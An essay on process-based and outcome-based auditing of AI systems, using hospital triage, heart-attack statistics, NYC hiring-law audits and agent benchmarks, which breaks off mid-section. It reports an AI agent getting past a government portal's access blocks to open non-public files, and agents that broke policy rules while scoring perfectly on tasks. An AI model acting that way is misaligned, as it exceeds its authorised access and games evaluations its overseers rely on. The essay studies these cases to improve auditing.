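# Process-based and outcome-based auditing of AI systems by expert reviewers

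## What is audited, and two ways of judging it

An audit of an AI system is an independent examination of the system, or of the organization behind it, against a stated standard. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who work on such audits, defines the auditor's job as evaluating the system against specific criteria and giving findings and recommendations to the company, the public or another body such as a regulator. The auditor can do this in two ways. A process audit judges how people did the work, using records, interviews and observation. An outcome audit judges the measured results of the system in use, such as error rates, harms or incidents. Medicine has used both approaches since long before AI audits existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

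### A triage tool and the records it leaves

Triage in a hospital emergency department is a convenient example. Within minutes of a patient's arrival, a nurse decides how urgently that patient needs care. The most common American triage scale, the Emergency Severity Index, has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. Nurses have little time or information, and they often choose the wrong level. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), written by developers of an AI alternative, cites a study of 5.3 million visits in which one patient in three received the wrong level. Of the patients who needed life-stabilizing treatment, only 66% received level 1 or 2.

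Suppose the hospital installs an AI tool to help. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic study by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor's corporate group, describes a real one at three emergency departments in a single US health system. The tool uses what the nurse already records: age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in the hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, and will be admitted. If the probability of intensive care, death or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. The probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with an explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse can choose another level.

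Developing and running an AI system of this kind produces artifacts, which are records or other products that a reviewer can inspect. For the triage tool, these might include the following.

| Stage | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Planning | Statement of intended use: which patients, which departments, who has the last word. List of foreseeable harms. |
| Data collection | Data on past visits. A datasheet, which describes how people gathered, labeled and cleaned the data. Notes on which visits they left out. |
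| Training | Code. A log of experiments, including the versions that the team rejected. |
| Testing before release | Test reports, with results by age, sex and hospital. A model card, which summarizes the model's purpose and performance. Perhaps a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is safe enough for its stated use. |
| Installation | The thresholds and the reasons for them. The sign-off. Training material for nurses. |
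| Use | Logs of each recommendation and of the level that the nurse chose. Records of updates and complaints. |

If the system were an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, the logs would also include a transcript of its actions.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, give a similar checklist for medical AI. They rank access to the complete training data low, because a model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly on new patients. A good datasheet is more practical to obtain and can point to likely failures, such as poor performance on a group of patients with few examples in the data.

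The hospital can learn other things it needs to know only after the tool goes into use, such as whether patients with strokes reach a doctor sooner, whether anyone deteriorates in the waiting room after a mistaken level 4, whether some groups wait longer than others with the same illness, and whether nurses gradually stop checking the recommendation. At the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after installation, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. These results come from actual use, but they measure efficiency, so the safety of patients assigned the less urgent levels has to be measured separately.

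### Between process and outcome

The same record can serve both kinds of audit, which differ in the judgment the auditor makes. Given the log of cases in which a nurse overrode the tool, a process auditor would check whether anyone at the hospital reviews the overrides and follows them up. An outcome auditor would link the log to patients' later illnesses to see whether the nurse or the tool had been right more often.

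Machine-learning researchers also use "process-based" for training a model by rewarding sound reasoning steps, not only a correct final answer. This training changes how the model behaves, whereas in a process audit, reviewers judge how people, or AI agents working for them, did a piece of work.

A test score from before release fits neither category well. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews a Taiwanese study of 146 patients in which a model predicted hospital admission with an "area under the curve" of 0.836. Roughly, this means that for a randomly chosen pair of patients, one admitted and one sent home, the model gives the admitted patient the higher score about 84 times in 100. This figure measures the model's performance rather than how carefully it was built. It is also not evidence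 of how using the model would affect patients, because staff did not receive its predictions in real time. It is a surrogate measure, an early result that stands in for an outcome not yet observed.

A good result on a surrogate measure leads to a good outcome only if the label reflects what the hospital cares about, the new patients resemble the old ones, and nurses use the recommendation sensibly. The label here, admission, partly depends on doctors' habits and the number of free beds. Liu and colleagues describe a gap between preclinical tests and real-world performance, and attribute it to shifts in the input data, staff who trust the tool too much, and failures in small groups of patients that don't show up in the average.

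Research on triage tools still relies largely on surrogate measures. The review by Abdalhalim and colleagues found only six eligible studies, most of which measured accuracy or speed, and it identifies patient-centered outcomes as a gap in the evidence. This gap matters because even a rate of wrong advice, which is closer to patient outcomes than a test score is, does not measure harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a related review, reports rates of under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient needed) from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another. Differing definitions may explain part of this range, since the study with the lower rate counted only under-triage that could do harm. In the study with the higher rate, researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no patient whose safety had suffered.

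### Structure, process and outcome

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian (2005) identified three things an assessor of medical care can examine. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, and how their work is organized and paid for. Process is the care itself, including whether the doctor gathered the right information, justified the diagnosis and carried out the treatment competently. Outcome is the patient's recovery, restored function and survival.

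Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but listed many reasons for caution. Many things besides care affect a patient's health. Some outcomes take decades to appear, too late for the people who need the appraisal. A bad aggregate result also does not show where the fault lies. Process evidence shows only whether doctors applied what the profession already knows to be good care. He thought such judgments less stable and less final than outcome measurements, though sometimes more relevant. Structure is the easiest to inspect but provides the weakest evidence, because its connection with process and outcomes is often not well established.

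The scheme fits the triage tool fairly well. Structure covers the developer's staff and organization, such as whether the team includes an emergency nurse and who has the authority to stop a release. Process covers the choice of past visits, the labeling, the tests, and the team's response to bad test results. Outcome covers what happens to the patients. As for surrogates, Donabedian described an unbroken chain in which each intermediate end becomes the means to a further one, and he classed the measurement of these intermediate ends under process. With AI, it is safer to treat surrogates as a separate category, because a test score is easily mistaken for an outcome.

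*The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (1988) argues that assessors need detailed information about the causal connections among structure, process and outcome before they begin. For example, if nobody knows whether a certain kind of data check leads to fewer missed strokes, an auditor who confirms that the team did the check still can't tell whether it reduced the number of missed strokes.

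Donabedian raised a further difficulty with process evidence by asking whether assessors are rating the care or the record of it. In a study of hospital stays in Michigan, assessors read the patients' records and also interviewed the attending physicians. The interviews changed their verdict on whether the patient needed to be in the hospital, or for how long, in 12.6% of cases. Records can also be wrong. At one hospital the pathologist reported an overgrowth of the uterine lining in 60% to 65% of tissue samples, but a re-examination found it in 5% to 8%. An auditor of the triage tool faces both problems, because a careful team may write little down and a tidy experiment log may omit the runs that failed. Process auditors therefore have reason to interview people and repeat some of the tests themselves.

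### How AI auditing drew the line

The literature on AI auditing has its own distinction between technology-oriented and process-oriented audits. In a technology-oriented audit, the auditor feeds the system many inputs and studies the outputs. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools are an example. In a process-oriented audit, the auditor examines the developer's procedures and quality management: how the company trains its staff, assembles data, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards.

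The division between process-oriented and technology-oriented audits does not match the one between process and outcome well. A process-oriented audit covers both structure and process in Donabedian's sense. A technology-oriented audit may yield a surrogate or an outcome, depending on where the inputs come from. If an auditor invents pairs of patients who differ only in sex and compares the triage levels that the tool recommends, the result is a surrogate, because it describes the tool's behavior under test rather than its effect on real patients. An audit by the news organization ProPublica, by contrast, yielded an outcome, because it examined the scores that a commercial tool in use gave to real criminal defendants. As *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts, ProPublica showed that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

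Outsiders can often audit outcomes by testing a system's outputs without the developer's cooperation, but these tests explain less about the causes of a problem than a process audit does. If the triage tool underrates older women, testing may well reveal it. The auditor needs the developer's records to learn whether the cause is a shortage of older women in the data or a threshold that nobody checked. An auditor can use both approaches, and a thorough process audit usually includes some testing.

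### The development file as audit material

Around 2020, the best-known audits of AI systems came from outsiders who examined products after launch and could see only the outputs. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them at Google, proposed something closer to the practice of aerospace and medical-device companies. A company's own audit team would follow a product before launch and collect documents at each of five stages, which the paper abbreviates as SMACTR:

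- **Scoping.** The product team hands over its requirements and its declared ethical principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
- **Mapping.** The auditors record who built what, interview staff, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways in which a design could fail and deciding which matter most.
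- **Artifact collection.** The auditors check that the expected documents exist, including datasheets and model cards. Where documents are missing, they may require the team to write them, or write them themselves.
- **Testing.** The auditors probe the system, starting with the failures that the earlier analysis ranked highest.
- **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers compare the results with the declared principles and agree on repairs. Everything goes into a design history file, a practice that US law already required of medical-device makers.

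One of the paper's two examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for the training images shows that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives an auditor reason to test the system on older faces before the first booth opens. The other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Both are invented, so the paper shows how such an audit would run but gives no evidence that it prevents harm.

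Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages to medicine and illustrated them with an audit of a real system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has since turned this kind of documentation from good practice into a legal duty. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces duties to keep technical documentation and logs through several of the Act's articles.

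### What to ask of any audit

For every audit design, we can ask what reviewers can detect from the evidence, whether other reviewers would agree with the finding, and who acts on it.

Process and outcome evidence can each reveal problems that the other misses. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) argues that process measures are more sensitive to differences in the quality of care, while outcomes also reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as an operator's skill. But outcomes also differ for other reasons, such as chance and how sick the patients were to begin with. In AI, Liu and colleagues mention the risk that a system will diagnose skin cancer from the marks that surgeons draw on the skin. Its answers may be correct while the marks are there, but the researchers still count this as an error. A reviewer who examines how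 the system reaches its answers may find the error before the results get worse.

Reviewers can disagree even when they use numerical scores. In the hip-fracture audit, the auditors scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 on severity and on frequency, then ranked the risks by combined score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and warn against treating the total as a measure of safety. A second team might well rank a different risk first.

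The people who discover a fault often cannot repair it. According to Liu and colleagues, a developer can retrain the model or change a threshold, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. Raji and colleagues want the company to identify the decision makers who can respond to an audit, because its results may be ambiguous. Internal auditors are in principle well placed to get a fault repaired, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* found little transparency about whether companies carry out internal auditors' recommendations. In one exception, news broke in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

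## What outcome metrics can detect, and how long they take

An outcome audit can show a difference in quality only after enough people have passed through the system for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. This may take weeks for common, serious harms, but for rare ones it can take longer than the system stays in use. The best-known calculation of this delay comes from medicine, and its arithmetic also applies to AI, though some of its assumptions don't.

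### Two hypothetical hospitals

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, asked how long it would take to notice that one hospital treats heart attacks worse than another. They imagined two British hospitals, each serving 300,000 people and admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. To make the comparison as easy as they could, they assumed that the two populations have the same mix of ages, social classes and ethnic groups, that family doctors refer the same kinds of patients, and that both hospitals define and diagnose heart attacks the same way. Any difference in deaths must therefore come from the care or from chance.

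Large trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors each reduce deaths after a heart attack. Mant and Hicks assumed that 30% of patients die within 30 days in a hospital that uses none of these drugs, which was the worst rate in a set of Scottish statistics. Combining the trial results, they estimated that about 14% would die in a hospital that gave the drugs to every suitable patient, saving 74 lives a year. Between these two rates, deaths fall in proportion to use of the drugs, so a death rate of 25% corresponds to 31% use.

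The calculation of how much data an auditor would need used two conventional settings, 5% significance and 80% power. With these settings, an auditor would wrongly find a difference between two equally good hospitals 5% of the time, and would detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. Hospital A uses none of the drugs, and 30% of its patients die.

| Death rate in hospital B | Time needed to detect the difference in deaths | Use of the drugs in hospital B | Data needed to detect the difference in drug use |
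|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 73 years | about 6% | 4 months |
| 25% | 3 years | 31% | 27 patients per hospital, about three weeks |
| 21% | 1 year | about 56% | 12 patients per hospital, under two weeks |

A textbook approximation shows where the long waits come from. The number of patients needed in each hospital is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 follows from the choice of 5% significance and 80% power. For death rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives about 1,250 patients, a little under three years of admissions. For 30% and 29%, it gives about 32,600. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many patients. And the gap in deaths is always much smaller than the gap in treatment, since most patients survive without the drugs and some die despite them. A difference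 of 31 percentage points in drug use becomes a difference of only 5 points in deaths.

The difference that takes 73 years to detect is large enough to matter. A fall in mortality from 30% to 29% is a relative reduction of 3%, or one life saved per 100 patients. Mant and Hicks point out that this is a larger benefit than in one large trial of a beta blocker, where doctors would have had to treat 200 patients to save one life.

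Most of the assumptions favor the death rate as a measure. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only about 11% of untreated patients died. At that rate, full use of the drugs would save about 5 patients in 100 instead of 16, so an auditor who compared deaths would have to wait even longer.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that trials had already proved the drugs effective. Few checks in an AI audit are supported by comparable evidence, so the figure of 27 patients does not apply to AI audits.

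Where such evidence exists, a process measure also shows what to fix. *Assessing the quality of care*, a commentary in the same issue of the *BMJ*, gives the example of a hospital where only 30% of eligible patients receive a clot-dissolving drug within six hours. To improve, the hospital should give the drug to more eligible patients and give it sooner.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Death after a heart attack is common in these figures, but many of the harms that people fear from AI are rare, and an auditor may find no harm in the record. Such a record still limits how common the harm can be. By the "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no event, we can be 95% confident that the event's true rate is below about 3/n.

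If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

Suppose the hospital with the AI triage tool wants to be confident that the tool's mistakes kill fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. A first month of 3,000 visits without such a death rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 visits without one. Even a tool that meets the standard will often fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 visits without causing a death. After one death, the hospital would need about 47,000 visits in total, with no second death, to reach the same confidence.

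The calculation also assumes that the hospital recognizes every death the tool caused. If it recognizes only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

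That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the company would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. To show with 80% power that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

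Fleets have grown since then. According to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, Waymo reported about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. A fleet can therefore reach the smallest of RAND's totals, but only once its cars are carrying the public.

An auditor can shorten the wait by counting a less serious harm that happens more often. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads. RAND's fleet could therefore match the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. The auditor then has to assume that a car that avoids injuries also avoids deaths, so the injury rate is partly a surrogate for the death rate.

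Software can accumulate cases much faster than cars can. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and one in a million leads to harm, there will be ten harmful conversations a day. But those ten are hard for an auditor to find, because the harm may occur weeks later and out of the developer's sight.

### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Mant and Hicks assumed that their two hospitals had identical patients, but auditors have to compare different populations. When the Scottish Office published death rates for Scottish hospitals, it warned that differences between them were likely to reflect the patients more than the care. The same would be true of two hospitals using the same triage tool if one served a retirement town. Statisticians can adjust for age and illness, but only as far as the records describe them.

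Hospitals also differ in how they define outcomes. *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* gives the example of infections after surgery, whose definitions vary widely. Substituting an easier measure may only add new differences. For example, diabetic patients' blood sugar control depends partly on their willingness to follow the treatment, and patients' satisfaction depends partly on their expectations. An auditor who compared complaints about an AI tool across hospitals would have the same problem, because complaints also depend partly on expectations.

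Some harms are never recorded. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes on American roads go unreported. This could make a driverless car look worse than it is, because its sensors may record every minor collision while human drivers leave many of theirs unreported. The human benchmark also changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and much of the improvement came from better vehicle design.

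An AI system can change before auditors have enough outcome data to evaluate it. If the vendor of the triage tool replaced its model every six months, three years of data, the amount Mant and Hicks needed to tell 30% from 25%, would cover six versions. If the first five versions each missed 2% of strokes and the sixth missed 4%, the average would be about 2.3%, assuming equal numbers of patients. The auditor might well attribute the rise to chance. Analyzing only the latest version would avoid diluting the increase but leave a sixth of the data, and the vendor might replace that version before the analysis was complete.

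### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The case shows how long the people who track outcomes can take to learn of one. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal OpenAI evaluation. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and opened both public and non-public files.

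TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of the dates, and Jose and Thomas (2026) reported the government's announcement in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
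| September 15 | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

The intrusion went undetected for 54 days. The government's systems missed it, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing its models' past activity. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without the July incident, the breach might have gone undetected for longer. OpenAI then took another 30 days to report the breach. It said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. It then sent its notice to a public mailbox.

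The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But a more harmful breach could have followed the same sequence. Jose and Thomas describe this breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. An auditor relying on public reports in early September would probably have counted no such cases.

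A cluster of disclosures is hard to interpret. ITPro notes that OpenAI had revealed six other cases of misbehaving agents the week before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* attributes some of the company's late disclosures to late detection and others to a decision to wait. The number of cases published in a given month therefore depends on when the company searched and when it chose to publish, as well as on how its agents behaved. To calculate a rate of misbehavior, an auditor would also need to know how many comparable tasks the agents had run.

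### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required outcome audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary on its website.

The central figure is the impact ratio, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as follows:

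impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool scores applicants without selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

In the department's invented example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants have the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no threshold.

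The example also shows how chance affects the ratio. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79 against white men, the most-selected combination of race and sex. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants is above 0.8, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups of this size less than 1% of the time. A ratio without a sample size can therefore mislead in either direction. The rule requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each group, and it lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

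For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to job seekers. They couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have kept an unfavorable audit private. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

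Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier, smaller collection used in *Null Compliance*, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

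The larger problem was that 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the city's invented example, which has 250 such applicants, the ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if all of them were Black. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

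Some of the audits did not measure outcomes. The rule allows test data when an employer lacks enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which yields no information about the tool. Three-quarters of the reports did use data from real hiring, but the rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that reflects mostly other companies' applicants. The audits often lacked version numbers, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool.

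Official enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to learn of violations, yet 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a low number of complaints was not evidence that employers were following the law.

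The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since expanded. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a summary by another law firm, WilmerHale, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. It also lists the hiring law among those the department enforces.

Even a well-conducted audit may change nothing, because the city does not require employers to act on a bad result. But a published low ratio could help an applicant bring a discrimination claim under state law. Since December 2025, that law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's effects, whatever the employer intended, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

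### The case for outcomes

Despite these difficulties, outcomes are what people care about. A heart attack patient wants to survive, and the prescription matters only as a means to that. A job applicant wants a fair chance, whatever documents the vendor keeps.

Outcomes can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Mant and Hicks considered their analysis seriously limited because it covered only treatments already proved to work. It left out, for example, the skill of the team that responds to a cardiac arrest and the staff's ability to handle complications. If these skills have a large effect on survival, death rates become more useful compared with process measures. An auditor who counts prescriptions would miss a clumsy resuscitation team, but the team's failures would eventually show up in the death rate.

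The impact ratio has the same advantage. A tool may select fewer Black applicants because of its training data, a question on the application form, or something no auditor has put on a checklist. The ratio falls in every case, so the auditor can notice the disparity without a theory of its cause. But in the Medicare case, an evaluator who checked only whether the agent's figures on medical spending were correct could have missed the break-in.

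*Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* suggests that outcome data are worth collecting only when the quality of care can make a real difference to the outcome and the outcome is common enough for an auditor to detect that difference. *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* suggests that outcome data are likely to be most useful for the most technically demanding services, such as heart treatment for children, where more of the variation in results may come from the quality of the work. A hiring tool that screens thousands of applicants a month meets both conditions, provided that someone records who the applicants are. Auditors have to rely mainly on other evidence for an AI system whose worst failure might occur once in several years, because such a failure is too rare to meet the second condition.

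## Whether sound procedure predicts good results

When harms are too rare to count, an auditor has to judge a team's procedure rather than its results. This helps only if careful work leads to good results more often than careless work does. In any single case, luck can still give a careful team a bad result or a careless team a good one.

### Four combinations

| Process | Outcome | Possible explanations | What the auditor should do |
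|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | The procedures worked, or the cases were easy. | Check whether the results hold in harder cases. |
| Sound | Bad | Bad luck, a cause outside the system, or a hazard that no procedure covers. | Look for a pattern in the bad cases before blaming the team. Consider a new check. |
| Poor | Good | Luck, a rule that makes no difference, or harm that nobody measured. | Report the fault anyway, and find out which explanation applies. |
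| Poor | Bad | The fault caused the harm, or the two coincided. | Trace the harm back to the fault before recommending a repair. |

Poor work with a good result is the hardest combination to interpret. Suppose the developer of the hospital triage tool never tested it on patients over 80, and after a year nobody has linked a death to it. The tool may happen to work well for these patients, or it may have contributed to deaths without anyone noticing the connection.

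When bad results are rare, a good result is weak evidence that the work behind it was sound. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and their tools cause a serious incident in the first year 6% of the time, compared with 2% for careful developers' tools. A year without an incident lowers the probability that a developer is careless only from 50% to 49%, while an incident raises it to 75%. An incident is therefore a good reason to examine a developer's records, though auditors have little reason to skip them after a year without one. An auditor can't infer carelessness from an incident alone, because a quarter of incidents would come from careful developers.

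### What makes a criterion valid

Process auditing assumes that the auditor can tell sound work from poor work. The auditor compares the work with criteria, such as "the team tested the tool on each age group", and the audit predicts outcomes only if meeting those criteria changes the outcomes. Donabedian wanted assessors to know about this causal link before they began assessing.

A correlation between sound procedure and good results does not establish that the procedure causes the results. Hospitals that keep tidy records may have fewer deaths because they also have more experienced nurses, in which case copying the record-keeping would not reduce deaths at another hospital. Randomized trials provide the best evidence. Mant and Hicks had such evidence for the heart attack drugs they considered, but AI auditors mostly lack it.

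The size of the effect also matters. If a check prevents one missed stroke in 100,000 visits, a developer can meet the criterion perfectly without any visible change in the results. The check can still be useful, because some rules exist for rare events. A bank that stops verifying its callers' identities will serve most of them just as well, and faster, but it will be more vulnerable to impostors. An auditor who finds no link between a rule and ordinary results therefore has to ask what the rule is for before calling it pointless.

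### Hospital scores and deaths

Medicine has tested on a large scale whether sound procedure predicts good results. The American government's Hospital Compare website publishes scores for how well hospitals carry out recommended care. A 2010 national study by Werner and colleagues compared hospitals before and after the website began. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes this study.

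| Condition | Rise in process score (percentage points) | Change in death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3.3 | Fell by 0.6 points |
| Heart failure | 7.6 | No effect |
| Pneumonia | 8.8 | Listed as no effect |

Deaths clearly fell only where the score rose least. Pneumonia deaths may also have fallen slightly, since the review lists the change of 0.2 points as no effect but the interval it gives excludes zero. If every point on these scores represented the same amount of life-saving care, pneumonia deaths should have fallen the most.

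The size of the heart attack result is at least plausible. In Mant and Hicks's calculation, drug use 31 points higher meant 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients, so a rise of 3.3 points would mean about 0.5 fewer. The comparison is rough, because the score and the drug bundle are different measures. A before-and-after study also can't rule out that heart attack deaths were already falling for other reasons.

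The same review summarizes a trial in Ontario in which Tu and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned hospitals to receive public report cards on their heart care. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 percentage points lower in the hospitals with report cards, but the process score for heart attacks rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The fall in deaths may also have been chance, since its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9 points. If it was real, most of it probably came from improvements that the score didn't cover.

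Payment for good scores did not clearly help either. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, another review, describes a 2009 study by Ryan of a Medicare program that published hospitals' quality scores and paid hospitals for good ones. Ryan compared hospitals inside and outside the program between 2000 and 2006 and found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days from heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, or after bypass surgery.

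These studies show that a rising score is weak evidence of fewer deaths unless the auditor knows what went into the score. An AI audit that reports the percentage of checks completed has the same weakness. The studies do not show that process is irrelevant, since some of the treatments counted in such scores have passed large trials.

### Agents that succeed while breaking the rules

Researchers can study this question much faster with AI agents than with hospitals, because a computer can record every step of hundreds of tasks and score every result. Two studies from 2026 did this with versions of τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders, and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent's score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

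*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that looks for broken rules in the transcripts. An AI model turns the agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules. For the airline desk, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. The model also predicts the steps the task should take. It then compares the transcript with the rules and the predicted steps, and gives scores from 0 to 100.

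The researchers ran AgentPex on 424 transcripts from three agents. One agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an old model from 2024), had 58 transcripts with a perfect task score. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83%.

In one of these tasks, a customer with seven flight reservations suspected that some were duplicates. The agent found the conflicts, canceled the right two flights and received a perfect score. But it broke its instructions by writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, and by making a subjective comment that the new itinerary made more sense. It also never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations, a step that came from AgentPex's own predicted plan. Sharma and colleagues argue that this omission matters in real use, where a tool can fail without an error message.

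The figure of 83% shows that a perfect score can coexist with broken rules. To learn whether broken rules predict failure, we need to compare successful tasks with failed ones. Sharma and colleagues compared scores for the agent's written output, which averaged 70.2 in successful tasks and 56.9 in failed ones. The area under the curve was 0.68, better than chance (0.5), but at a cutoff of 65 the score caught only 48% of the failures.

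The paper's counts also allow a rougher comparison. At most 12 of Claude's 140 transcripts had no violations. Ten of these had a perfect task score, compared with 48 of the rest. The link looks strong, but it depends on a dozen transcripts. Long conversations may also explain part of it, because they give an agent more chances to break a rule and to fail.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, took a stricter approach, which they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They count a success only if the transcript also passes six checks:

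- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data as the tools had returned them.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The adjusted score is a product:

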